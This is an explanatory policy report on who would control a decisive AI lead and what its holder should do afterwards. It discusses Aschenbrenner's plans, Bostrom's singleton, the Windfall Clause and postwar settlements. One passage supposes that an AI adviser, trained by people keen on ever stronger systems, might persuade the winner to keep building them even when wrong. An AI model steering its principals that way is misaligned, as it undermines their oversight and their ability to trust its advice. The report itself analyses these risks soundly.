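# Planning for the aftermath of a decisive AI capability lead

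## What a decisive AI lead is and what planning for its aftermath means

Companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI) often describe their work as a race. If one of them pulled so far ahead that nobody could catch up, it would have to decide who controls the leading system, by what right, and how to treat the beaten rivals and everyone else. A plan for getting ahead does not cover these decisions. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen grants people who favour racing the premise that the United States reaches human-level AI a year before China, or two at most, and asks them, "Then what?"

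Branwen then lists what the winner might do with that year. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, lobby the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or license the technology to Beijing to placate it. It could also do nothing, have a year of economic growth above 10%, and let the rival systems arrive. Branwen wants race advocates to say which option they have in mind, who the "you" in "you win" is, and why a government would choose that person's preferred option.

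Branwen calls it unserious to leave the planning to the new AI, because if the only plans that would work are ones the winner refuses to carry out, a smarter adviser will just recommend one of them again. This argument assumes that the list of workable plans is complete. Someone who expects AI to add to it, perhaps by finding a new way of verifying treaties, can reject that assumption. But they are betting on an option nobody can yet describe, and they still have to decide who asks the AI and who must live with the answer.

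### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites a similar definition from Google. OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Matching people is easier than outperforming them, and a system could do well on cognitive tests long before it could do most paid jobs.

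Forecast dates for AGI depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are now old, but the gap between them shows that a promise that takes effect "when AGI arrives" is only as clear as the definition behind it. Some official texts don't define AGI at all. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act, ordered the Pentagon to form a committee to plan for AI that approaches or achieves AGI. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

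Transformative AI is defined by its effect, which is to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term to AGI. He has proposed that AI becomes transformative once it passes an "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by money, a threshold *Pathways to AGI* also records. AI passes the test for a job if, roughly, an employer would hire it without being able to tell it from a person. A company could have AGI in its laboratory for some time before society changed that much, and many of the decisions Branwen asks about would be made during that time.

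A capability lead is the gap between one actor's best AI system and its nearest rival's, usually stated in months. A lead does not automatically give that actor power. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that copies of a very capable AI might work for many owners across society. Together, the copies could outperform the rest of humanity without anyone being able to dictate terms.

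### How a lead could become lasting dominance

Bostrom calls a technological lead that does confer such power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder can dominate all rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book Grace summarises, the lead must be large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom asks separately whether any project will gain such an advantage and whether it will then use it.

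A project could gain a decisive lead if AI progress became fast enough. Past technology projects typically led their nearest followers by a few months to a few years, which is ordinarily a small advantage. Bostrom argues that AI able to improve AI could make progress accelerate, an episode usually called a takeoff or an intelligence explosion. The same lead in time would then produce a larger gap in capability. A project six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. (Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.) The follower may therefore have begun its own takeoff and still be much less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Grace's summary lists several other factors that affect the gap, including how quickly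 ideas spread and whether a government seizes the gains.

Grace's guide also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller jump, but it would still have to be one that others couldn't quickly copy.

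*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how a leader that has made such a jump could use its technology to stop others from catching up, above all in the fields its own security depends on. The result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. With good enough surveillance it might also be permanent, which is why the stakes of the aftermath are high. Today a badly run state falls behind its neighbours, loses people to emigration or provokes an intervention. Bostrom points out that none of these correctives would work under a bad singleton, because there would be no independent states outside it.

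*Superintelligence* distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay that tries to make the concept testable, includes willingness in the definition. An actor has the advantage only if it has both the ability and the "plausible political will" to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. A weapon that would kill 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group the advantage, but not a democracy that would never use it. Under this definition, a state does not know whether its lead is decisive until it has decided what it is willing to do to its rivals, which is a problem for anyone who proposes to win first and plan later.

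### Three kinds of win

Winning in AI may mean that a state beats rival states, a company beats its market competitors, or a company escapes the control of the government meant to regulate it. Each outcome would leave a different loser with different means of fighting back.

Most strategic writing on a decisive AI lead concerns states. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe the expectation behind this writing, that the first state to reach AGI will gain an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the winner could use threats or military action to stop all other AI programmes. States now live in what scholars call anarchy, with no authority above them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple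 Risk of an AI Race*, write that a decisive advantage could replace this anarchy with hierarchy.

Winning a market gives a company much less than a decisive AI lead would. The company takes customers from its competitors, but it is still subject to courts and tax authorities, and it may not stay ahead. Contributors to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argue that AI products show few network effects (the tendency of a service to become more valuable as more people use it), so a first mover would struggle to keep its position.

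A company that escaped its government's control would be a different case, and its market share would matter little. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, any group in control of a superintelligence would be powerful enough to ignore political checks and balances. This is an inference about a technology nobody has, and Bostrom gives a reason to doubt it. He argues that large powers that see an intelligence explosion coming may monitor the project or take it over, though he allows that they may not notice in time. OpenAI's *Our principles* addresses the worry by promising that key decisions about AI will go through democratic processes and are "not just made by AI labs".

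Confusing these outcomes leads to bad inferences. Suppose an American company builds a system that no one in China can match. This is a national victory for the United States only if Washington can direct the company. If it can't, the company has won and both governments have lost, though Washington may not realize this at first.

Official US statements also use "winning" in different senses. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, calls itself a "roadmap to win the race". In its preamble, as reported by Computer Weekly, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which sounds like a decisive strategic advantage. The government's *AI Action Plan* website gives a more commercial version, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets global standards and gains the economic and security benefits. Kahl and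 Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying that if 80% of the world uses American AI technology, "that's winning". Market share is a poor measure of a decisive advantage, because a country could reach 80% with a lead of a few weeks, or hold an overwhelming military lead with hardly any foreign customers.

Scholars have mostly tried to avoid defining the AI race by a single finish line. Kahl and Mitre count five contests between the United States and China, of which reaching AGI is only one; the others concern military use, use across the economy, control of the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both sides should want to avoid. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends preparing for a long effort to adopt AI instead of a sprint to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning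 the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, defines the winner as whoever accumulates the most benefit over time after subtracting the harm from AI accidents and misuse, so a country could reach AGI first and still lose.

*Contain and verify*, by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, sets a much harder condition for winning. It argues that being first is not enough, because a Chinese system able to disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally would be dangerous however good the American one was. To end the competition, the United States would need to keep China below some level of capability and be able to confirm that China had stopped trying. The essay adds that methods for confirming this are badly understudied. Of all these meanings of winning, only dominance and containment give one actor the power to set terms for the rest. An actor with 80% of a market, for example, would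 still face a rival state with its own AI and army.

### Six questions about the aftermath

An aftermath plan states what the holder of a decisive AI lead will do with it. Two other kinds of plan can look similar. A plan to win is about getting the lead. For example, the headings of *America's AI Action Plan* cover permits, power grids, chip factories, exports and export controls. A safety plan is about whether the AI does what its developers intend. It could succeed completely and still leave the aftermath open, because someone would have to decide what instructions to give the AI. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is a borderline case. In its Charter, the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. The clause covers whom OpenAI would allow to win, but not what the winner would do next.

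Six questions separate an aftermath plan from its neighbours:

1. Who decides? A chief executive, a company board, a president and a legislature could each claim the final word on whether to disable a rival's data centres.
2. By what authority? A vote in Congress might give that decision legitimacy (acceptance, by those subject to a power, that its holder has a right to it) among Americans and none in Brazil.
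3. What does the holder do about rivals? It might offer China a licence for the leading system in return for inspections of Chinese data centres.
4. How does it share the gains? It could sell access at the market price, or pay a fixed part of the profits to countries that have no AI industry.
5. When and how does its exceptional power end? The Pentagon committee that Congress created in Section 1535 lapses on December 31, 2027, and a law granting emergency powers over AI could carry a date in the same way.
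6. What happens if the plan fails? A rival system might appear in the eighth month of a lead that the holder expected to last two years.

The list was written for this report to compare plans, and no company or government has agreed to answer its questions. The questions about decision and authority could be merged, but they are separate here because a plan can name a decision-maker precisely without giving anyone outside the organization a reason to obey.

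Researchers and commentators disagree about whether to try to answer these questions now, and most hold one of four views. Some think a country should secure the lead before working out the details, because a country that falls behind will have no say in the terms. Others want to settle the terms first, because agreement is easier and fairer before anyone knows who will hold the power. Bostrom suggested something similar when he remarked that a singleton created in advance might have shared benefits more equally. A third group, including Rendall and colleagues and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, thinks no one should win because the race itself is the danger. A fourth, including the Lawfare contributors, expects knowledge to leak too fast for any lead to last long enough to need an aftermath plan.

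## The case for winning first and settling terms later

People who favor winning first usually accept that a victory needs terms, but they think the terms matter less than who writes them. The former US senator Kyrsten Sinema, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, wants America to ensure that its values "are the values of the world". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, gives a more worried version, in which the "Free World" must win the race to AGI and then deal with existential risks "that remain for any winner". The fullest early statement of the view is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

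### What Aschenbrenner proposed

In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American edge in the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If AI progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. He argues that the United States should aim for a lead of about two years and, once it is clear that it will win, offer China and other adversaries a deal. America would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety rules and a ban on proliferation. Aschenbrenner expects them to accept because they would know they had lost. He thinks America would want the deal too, because a desperate rival might sabotage its AI projects.

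In another essay in the series, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of AGI, perhaps through a joint venture with AI labs and cloud companies. Close allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A wider group, including non-democracies, would get an offer modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. These countries would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. Private companies could develop civilian uses once "the initial peril has passed".

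Aschenbrenner offers more of a plan for the aftermath than race advocates usually do. In a critique of the race written for the research group Convergence Analysis and posted on the forum LessWrong, Mateusz says that advocates don't discuss what follows victory, and the only exception he names is the coalition of democracies proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Aschenbrenner's plan should count as a second exception.

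But the plan has large gaps. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command instead of a chief executive's, and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials, yet he admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the checks and balances would work. The plan gives nobody the job of declaring the peril over. If China refuses the deal, his only fallback is enforcement. His nuclear precedent was also slow, whereas his plan would give America about two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs, and by then five countries had nuclear weapons.

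Many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article listing predictions that came true, including that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defence budget and that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he argued in a November 2026 letter to his hedge fund's investors that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that 2027 could bring three years of progress. Faisal points out that he has a financial stake in this claim. If he is right, a lead of the same number of months will mean a larger gap in capability, but the winner will also have to settle terms faster.

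The idea of a decisive advantage was already popular in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how it spread among US officials after ChatGPT's release, and how preventing China from being the first to reach AGI became a strategy. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, objects that calling such a race inevitable helps bring it about.

There is less sign of the government project. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Babin (2026), a Republican congressman, urges America to do "whatever it takes" to win, but through smart policy and without government control. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, judged in *Import AI 473* in September 2026 that US strategy mostly amounts to acceleration, relying on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product. Aschenbrenner's deal with China needs someone with the authority to offer it, and acceleration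 alone doesn't give anyone that authority.

### A rival's victory would be worse

Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that he doesn't know what the right values are, so his case rests on trust in systems that can notice and correct their mistakes, not on the superiority of American values. A dictatorship with superintelligence might never have to correct anything, because its police and soldiers would be machines that always obey, and no general could lead a coup. Anthropic similarly warns of "automated repression at scale" if authoritarian states take the lead. On this view, a badly planned American victory could be repaired later, unlike a Chinese one.

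However, machines could obey an American president just as completely. Aschenbrenner would trust the US government with superintelligence partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, but an automated army would remove that safeguard. *China won't win the AI race* mentions fears that the United States could itself become authoritarian, under an existing government or after a coup. A defender can reply that America is still more likely to avoid this because it starts with courts and elections. That seems right to the extent that those institutions keep their power, which is a reason to decide which orders the machines must refuse before the army depends on them.

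The argument also has a gap, because the harm of a rival's victory counts against planning only if planning makes winning less likely. Suppose a planned victory is worth 100, an unplanned one 80 and a rival's victory 0, and that a country which doesn't plan has an 80% chance of winning. Planning is then worthwhile unless it lowers that chance by more than 16 percentage points. If a rival's victory is worth minus 900, the limit falls to 1.6 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument is strongest for people who think a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. They should refuse to give up even a little speed in order to plan.

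A few dozen lawyers and diplomats probably wouldn't slow down an AI project much. A more plausible drawback is that publishing a plan for handling a defeated China would alarm China and might divide America's allies. Mateusz doubts that race advocates are vague for this reason, because people hiding their intentions would be unlikely to call publicly for a new Manhattan Project. A government worried about alarming others could plan in private, though that would do little to reassure anyone outside the government.

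### Terms need power behind them

A country that had already won the AI race could enforce the terms it offered, whereas terms agreed beforehand would need someone else to enforce them. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept so many thousands of nuclear weapons that a secret crash programme would not have changed much. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret programme could give one side that lead.

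Military superiority doesn't guarantee that the winner can impose its terms, as Aschenbrenner's example suggests. The coalition won the ground war against Iraq in 100 hours, but Saddam Hussein governed for another twelve years, though removing him was not the coalition's stated aim. Mateusz argues that much stronger countries have repeatedly failed to impose their will on weaker ones, and that America's advantage over China today is far smaller than the advantage those countries had.

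The best reply is that Aschenbrenner asks for much less than a change of government. China would have to stop building superintelligence and could otherwise run its own affairs. These terms are easier to enforce, but China would have to believe that a country able to destroy its nuclear forces would keep a promise to leave it alone. The offer would also come at a bad time, around the short window before one side gains a permanent lead, when Aschenbrenner expects a strong incentive to attack enemy data centres.

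### Plans made now will be wrong

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner compares managing an intelligence explosion to fighting a war. He imagines officials with ambiguous safety results who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model. Nobody can write down the right answer years ahead, and military planners face the same difficulty. A plan can also do harm by committing a government to terms that later prove foolish.

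Researchers at RAND start from the same uncertainty and recommend preparing anyway. Their strategy, Freedom of Action, which Clark summarises, treats several questions as open, including whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether governments can restrain AI development. The government would therefore spend money now to keep a range of strategies available, from American dominance to a joint project with China. It would develop technology for verifying agreements, gather better information on foreign computing power and write "break-glass" plans for crises. Waiting could close off some of these options, since a president who wants a verified treaty in 2029 can't have one if nobody has built the means of verification. Frelinger and Mueller would preserve options without trying to win, by making the AI ecosystem resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough.

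Improvised decisions can also close options. The first people to run a government AGI project would choose a chain of command and decide which allies could see the work, and whoever gained from those choices would defend them. A country that has been cooperating can still decide to race, but after years of racing it will struggle to persuade its rival that it now wants to cooperate. Aschenbrenner accepts part of this. He wants the government to step in a couple of years before the intelligence explosion because a late start would be more chaotic, but he doesn't say why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to settling the terms.

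Waiting makes more sense for decisions that depend on missing facts, such as whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run. But a government doesn't need to know how AI will develop to decide whether one person may order an attack on a rival's data centres, or whether emergency powers should have an expiry date.

### The winner will have AI to advise it

Aschenbrenner expects AI to provide the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human. A country with a decisive lead could put some of them to work on the settlement. They might search a draft constitution for loopholes or work out which terms China would accept. If so, the conclusions a committee reaches in 2026 may be of little use.

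But an adviser is of little use if the winner would refuse every plan that could work. Mateusz considers some of America's options if it is well ahead of China but can't simply dictate terms. It could bomb Chinese AI facilities, but China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and America didn't attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to stop a rival from catching up. It could launch a cyberattack instead, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years of preparation. Much of that work was gathering intelligence and arranging access, which Mateusz thinks is harder to automate than writing code. Mateusz concludes that racing for a lead is pointless if America would use none of the strategies the lead makes possible.

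An AI lead would still be of some use for defence, for example to protect American networks from a rival's AI. What a government refuses to do also depends on the likely consequences. A president who would never bomb a data centre might agree to switch it off remotely if nobody died and China couldn't hit back. Past presidents held back partly because they feared retaliation, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a president without that fear would do. This argument holds only if the lead is large enough to remove the fear, though. With a lead of the size Mateusz has in mind, AI advisers might find options that carry less risk of deaths or retaliation, but the winner couldn't count on it.

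Better advice would also leave some problems unsolved. An AI could predict how Brazilians would react to an American-run world order, but it couldn't consent on their behalf. The winner would have to trust the AI with only a few months to check it. An AI trained by people who believe in building ever more powerful systems might recommend building them, and a very persuasive AI might convince the winner even if it was wrong. A second, independently built AI could help catch such errors, if someone had arranged for one.

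### A lead buys time to slow down

A lead might appeal even to someone who cares mainly about safety, because it gives the leading project time to pause. A project two years ahead could stop for six months to study worrying test results and still be 18 months ahead, while a project two months ahead would fall behind if it stopped for that long. Aschenbrenner says the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead in this way.

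How well this works depends on the size of the lead. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Mateusz cites, puts China about six months behind the best internal American systems until early 2027, when China steals the leading model. A six-month delay would use up all of that lead. Everything else Aschenbrenner wants, including hardening infrastructure, rebuilding the armed forces and negotiating with China, would also have to fit into the same months. Some of this could happen at the same time, but every month spent leaves less time to settle the terms the winner had put off.

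Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists conditions under which American dominance could work. The leader would need a large lead, AI that is easy to control, or progress so fast that a small lead quickly grows. Its secrets would also have to spread slowly, and it would eventually have to share the benefits. A two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essays, also titled *Situational Awareness*, casts doubt on whether the secrets would spread slowly. If intelligence is cheap and widely available, concentrating computing power buys less geopolitical advantage. But the most advanced models, which matter most for a decisive lead, remain proprietary, as the scorecard acknowledges.

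Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether it would help or hurt America. If that is right, a developer could do ordinary safety work without being far ahead, and would need a large lead only for a long pause.

### Pausing once no rival is close

In one version of this view, the purpose of the lead is a long pause. Once no rival could catch up with a country or coalition, it would stop developing more powerful AI, perhaps for a century. Defenders would prefer an agreed pause sooner, but they think someone will probably gain unrivalled military power within a lifetime, which would remove the usual excuse for racing. The leader would use the AI it already had to keep the peace and prevent anyone from building superintelligence. That AI would have to be very reliable, but defenders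 think this job is narrower and safer than designing a long series of ever smarter successors.

Defenders of a longer pause raise the same question about more cooperative plans. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The defenders ask why anyone should go further so soon if the world is stable by then.

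Advocates of winning first expect one power to come out on top. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument in 1951. He predicted that by 2000, unless something unforeseen happened, the world would face human extinction, a collapse of population and civilisation, or a single government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of these happened. Critics conclude that a world of armed rivals can last much longer than it seems it should. Defenders answer that Russell expected weapons technology to keep accelerating, but it slowed down, and by 2000 nobody had built a reliable defence against nuclear missiles. These defenders expect AI to end the slowdown.

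The critics reply that Russell feared war once the Soviet Union had enough bombs, even without new technology. They credit the peace partly to coordination, such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Both sides may be partly right. Deterrence worked while neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove that condition. But if the treaty helped to preserve it, safety does not always require one side to win, and Russell's failed forecast is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that it does.

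The pause would also be hard to start. The people in charge would have just become rich and powerful by building stronger AI, much of the public would credit them with the victory, and their AI advisers might urge them to carry on. Critics also worry that victors who enjoy being in charge would never let the pause end. Defenders suggest fixing dates and voting rules in advance. For instance, humanity would send out its first interstellar colony ship after 200 years unless 80% of the population voted against it. The proposal would then no longer be purely a case for settling terms later, because its supporters would have to agree on what starts and ends the pause before anyone had won.

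## The case for settling terms before anyone wins

Like every plan to settle terms early, a pause with a fixed end date depends on a promise that the victors make before they win and keep when they no longer have to. Two companies that might each build the first AGI lose little by promising today to share the proceeds, because either could end up needing a share. Once one of them has won, it has to give up money to keep the promise and gets nothing in return.

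People who want to settle terms early argue that a party has reason to make promises before it knows the outcome. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) also expect better decisions while circumstances are calm than when some are much richer and the rest resent it. The difficulty is commitment, because a party has reason to break its promises once it knows the outcome.

### A worked example

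Suppose two sides compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. Each side values an amount x at the square root of x, so it values the whole prize at 10 and half the prize at 7.07. At even odds, competing is worth 5 to each side (half of 10), so both would rather split the prize equally.

If one side instead has an 80% chance of winning, competing is worth 8 to it, so it refuses an equal split but accepts 70/30, because 70 is worth 8.37. The weaker side gains too, because a certain 30 is worth 5.48 and its 20% chance of winning was worth only 2. The two sides can therefore still reach a deal when one is the clear favourite, but the favourite will get better terms, and the range of deals both would accept narrows as its chances improve.

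| Favourite's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Most the other side will concede | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 80% | 64 | 96 | 32 |
| 95% | 90.25 | 99.75 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 98.01 | 99.99 | 1.98 |

The table assumes both sides agree about the odds. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. With these values, a deal becomes impossible once both put their own chances above about 71%. Overconfidence could therefore prevent an early agreement even if nobody has pulled ahead.

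The example also assumes that half the prize is worth more than half as much as the whole. This seems right for money or medicine but is much less clear for power. A government that wants above all to be safe from every rival may think half the world's military power is worth very little, and so would rather gamble on getting all of it.

Fear of a disaster may not be another reason to agree. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AGI race as a game in which everyone suffers from a catastrophe no matter who causes it. A player that expects others to race anyway faces the same loss whether it joins them or not, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision. Fear would count for more if the player had reason to trust that its own restraint would make others stop.

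### Holding the winner to the deal

Suppose the favourite agrees to a 70/30 split and then wins. Keeping the deal is worth 8.37 to it, and taking everything is worth 10. An equal split would be fairer but harder to keep, because the favourite would gain even more by breaking it.

To remove the temptation, a penalty would have to be at least 30, or nearly 55 if the winner thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment. Alternatively, an outside enforcer such as a court could make the winner hand over the 30, if the winner couldn't ignore the court. The sides could also transfer some control in advance. If the weaker side already held one of two keys needed to run the leading AI, the winner would have to take the key by force, which is harder than withholding a payment.

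Timing also matters for penalties. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability can deter a leader from deploying an unsafe AGI while the leader is still unsure what the system will do. After an existential catastrophe, there may be nobody left to collect damages. Even if everyone survives, a winner with a decisive strategic advantage may be hard to punish, because the courts may depend on its goodwill.

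### Why some victors have limited their own power

Some victors have accepted limits on their power although nobody could easily have forced them to. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) tries to explain why in *After Victory*. He says the winner of a major war gains a "windfall" of power and can then dominate the other states, abandon them, or build a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, the winner has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

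Ikenberry argues that leading states have increasingly done this through institutions, beginning in 1815 and going further after each world war. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. It tried to keep as much freedom of action as it could, but membership still limited how it could use its power.

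In such a settlement, the winner gives up some of what it could take now, and in return weaker states accept rules that favour it and may outlast its period of greatest strength. The weaker states get some protection, though Ikenberry recognises that they might prefer to wait for the winner to decline and then ask for better terms. He compares a successful settlement to a constitution, because both "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept the result if it knows the winner can't use one victory to rule for ever.

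The trade is more likely when the gap in power is large, because the winner has more to offer and the others have more to fear. Ikenberry thinks democracy also helps, because democracies can bind themselves to institutions more credibly than other states can. He uses this to explain why Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO with so little resistance. In his account, they could see that Western institutions made the winners less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

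Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the balance of power, doubt that the limits are real. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises the book's account of restraint but is sceptical that interlocking institutions effectively limit a dominant state. *Rise and Fall of the Liberal International Order* (2018) defines institutions as rules that states follow because they believe it is in their interest. If that is all institutions are, a rule will fail just when a powerful state most wants to break it. In an exchange with Nau and Schweller, Robert Jervis replies that institutions can change states' incentives and the states themselves, partly through habit, though he concedes that habit is a weak force when vital interests are at stake.

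The historical evidence is thin, too. Ikenberry's main cases are four settlements, those of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and the one that followed the Cold War. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, complains that the book needs more history, and Roland (2003), in *Review by Alex Roland*, finds Ikenberry optimistic that America had discovered a workable formula. In *Reflections on After victory* (2019), Ikenberry considers how well his theory holds up after the Iraq War and the rise of China. Glaser (2019) makes the more basic objection that the idea of a liberal international order covers relations among its members but largely leaves out states outside it, such as the Soviet Union during the Cold War. An AI pact among American allies might similarly work well for them without reassuring China.

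Ikenberry's theory supports both sides of the argument about when to settle terms for AI. The victors he studied worked out much of their settlement after winning, which suggests that early agreement isn't always necessary. But they still needed other countries, and a winner that expects its lead to shrink has a selfish reason to establish rules that will protect it later. A state whose AI could keep it ahead permanently would have much less reason to do this. These precedents are therefore a less reliable guide to what a state would do if its lead were larger and more durable.

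### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a detailed proposal for binding AI companies before they win. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits for the common good if they ever become enormous. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause instead covered the company's behavior during the race. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall clause* credits Nick Bostrom with the original idea for the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues then developed at Oxford.

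O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Under their illustrative schedule, a company owes:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product;
- 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%;
- 20% of any profits between 1% and 10%;
- 50% of any profits above that.

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. When the report came out, only the Saudi oil company Aramco's estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of world product, the threshold at which payments begin. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06%.

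The promise is cheap to make while success is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which it would pay $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the present cost of the promise at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. By the same method, the cost would be about $1.4 trillion for a company with a 50% chance of earning such profits in five years. Companies therefore have more reason to refuse well before anyone wins, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that time is running out.

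Proponents of a clause committing AI companies to share windfall profits think a company might sign despite the cost, because the clause would please its employees and customers and make governments less likely to seize its profits. They cite Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, which by 1946 had made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation. It offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the profits. If the terms for sharing a windfall aren't agreed beforehand, the winner and a few officials may decide them between themselves.

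A company might also hesitate to sign a windfall clause because investors could prefer a competitor that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could give shares instead of cash, and issue new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to a model of AI competition and identifies two requirements: companies need a reason to join, and they must believe one another's promises.

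The clause is credible only if it can be enforced, so it would be a contract between the company and a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it. If the company didn't pay, the distributor could sue. The contract would cover subsidiaries so the company couldn't avoid paying by moving its profits around. Small payments before the windfall would help show a court that the company had meant to bind itself. Shareholders might sue to stop the larger payments, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to uphold a contract that was reasonable when the directors signed it.

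A company could also sell its AI to a buyer that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this wouldn't normally pay, because the clause would apply to the proceeds of the sale. But *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that an English court wouldn't force the company to break its contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith. The distributor could claim damages, but a judge who thought the windfall was "remote speculation" might award very little. A company on the verge of success would then usually find it cheaper to break its promise and risk losing a lawsuit than to make a certain payment.

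The student proposes having an expert panel estimate the damages, or promising the distributor a unique class of shares, which a court would be more willing to make the company hand over. Neither is foolproof. For instance, the company would want AI sceptics on the panel. The student shelved the project in 2023 and recommended asking an experienced barrister, so the analysis is a serious warning about how to draft the clause but doesn't settle the law.

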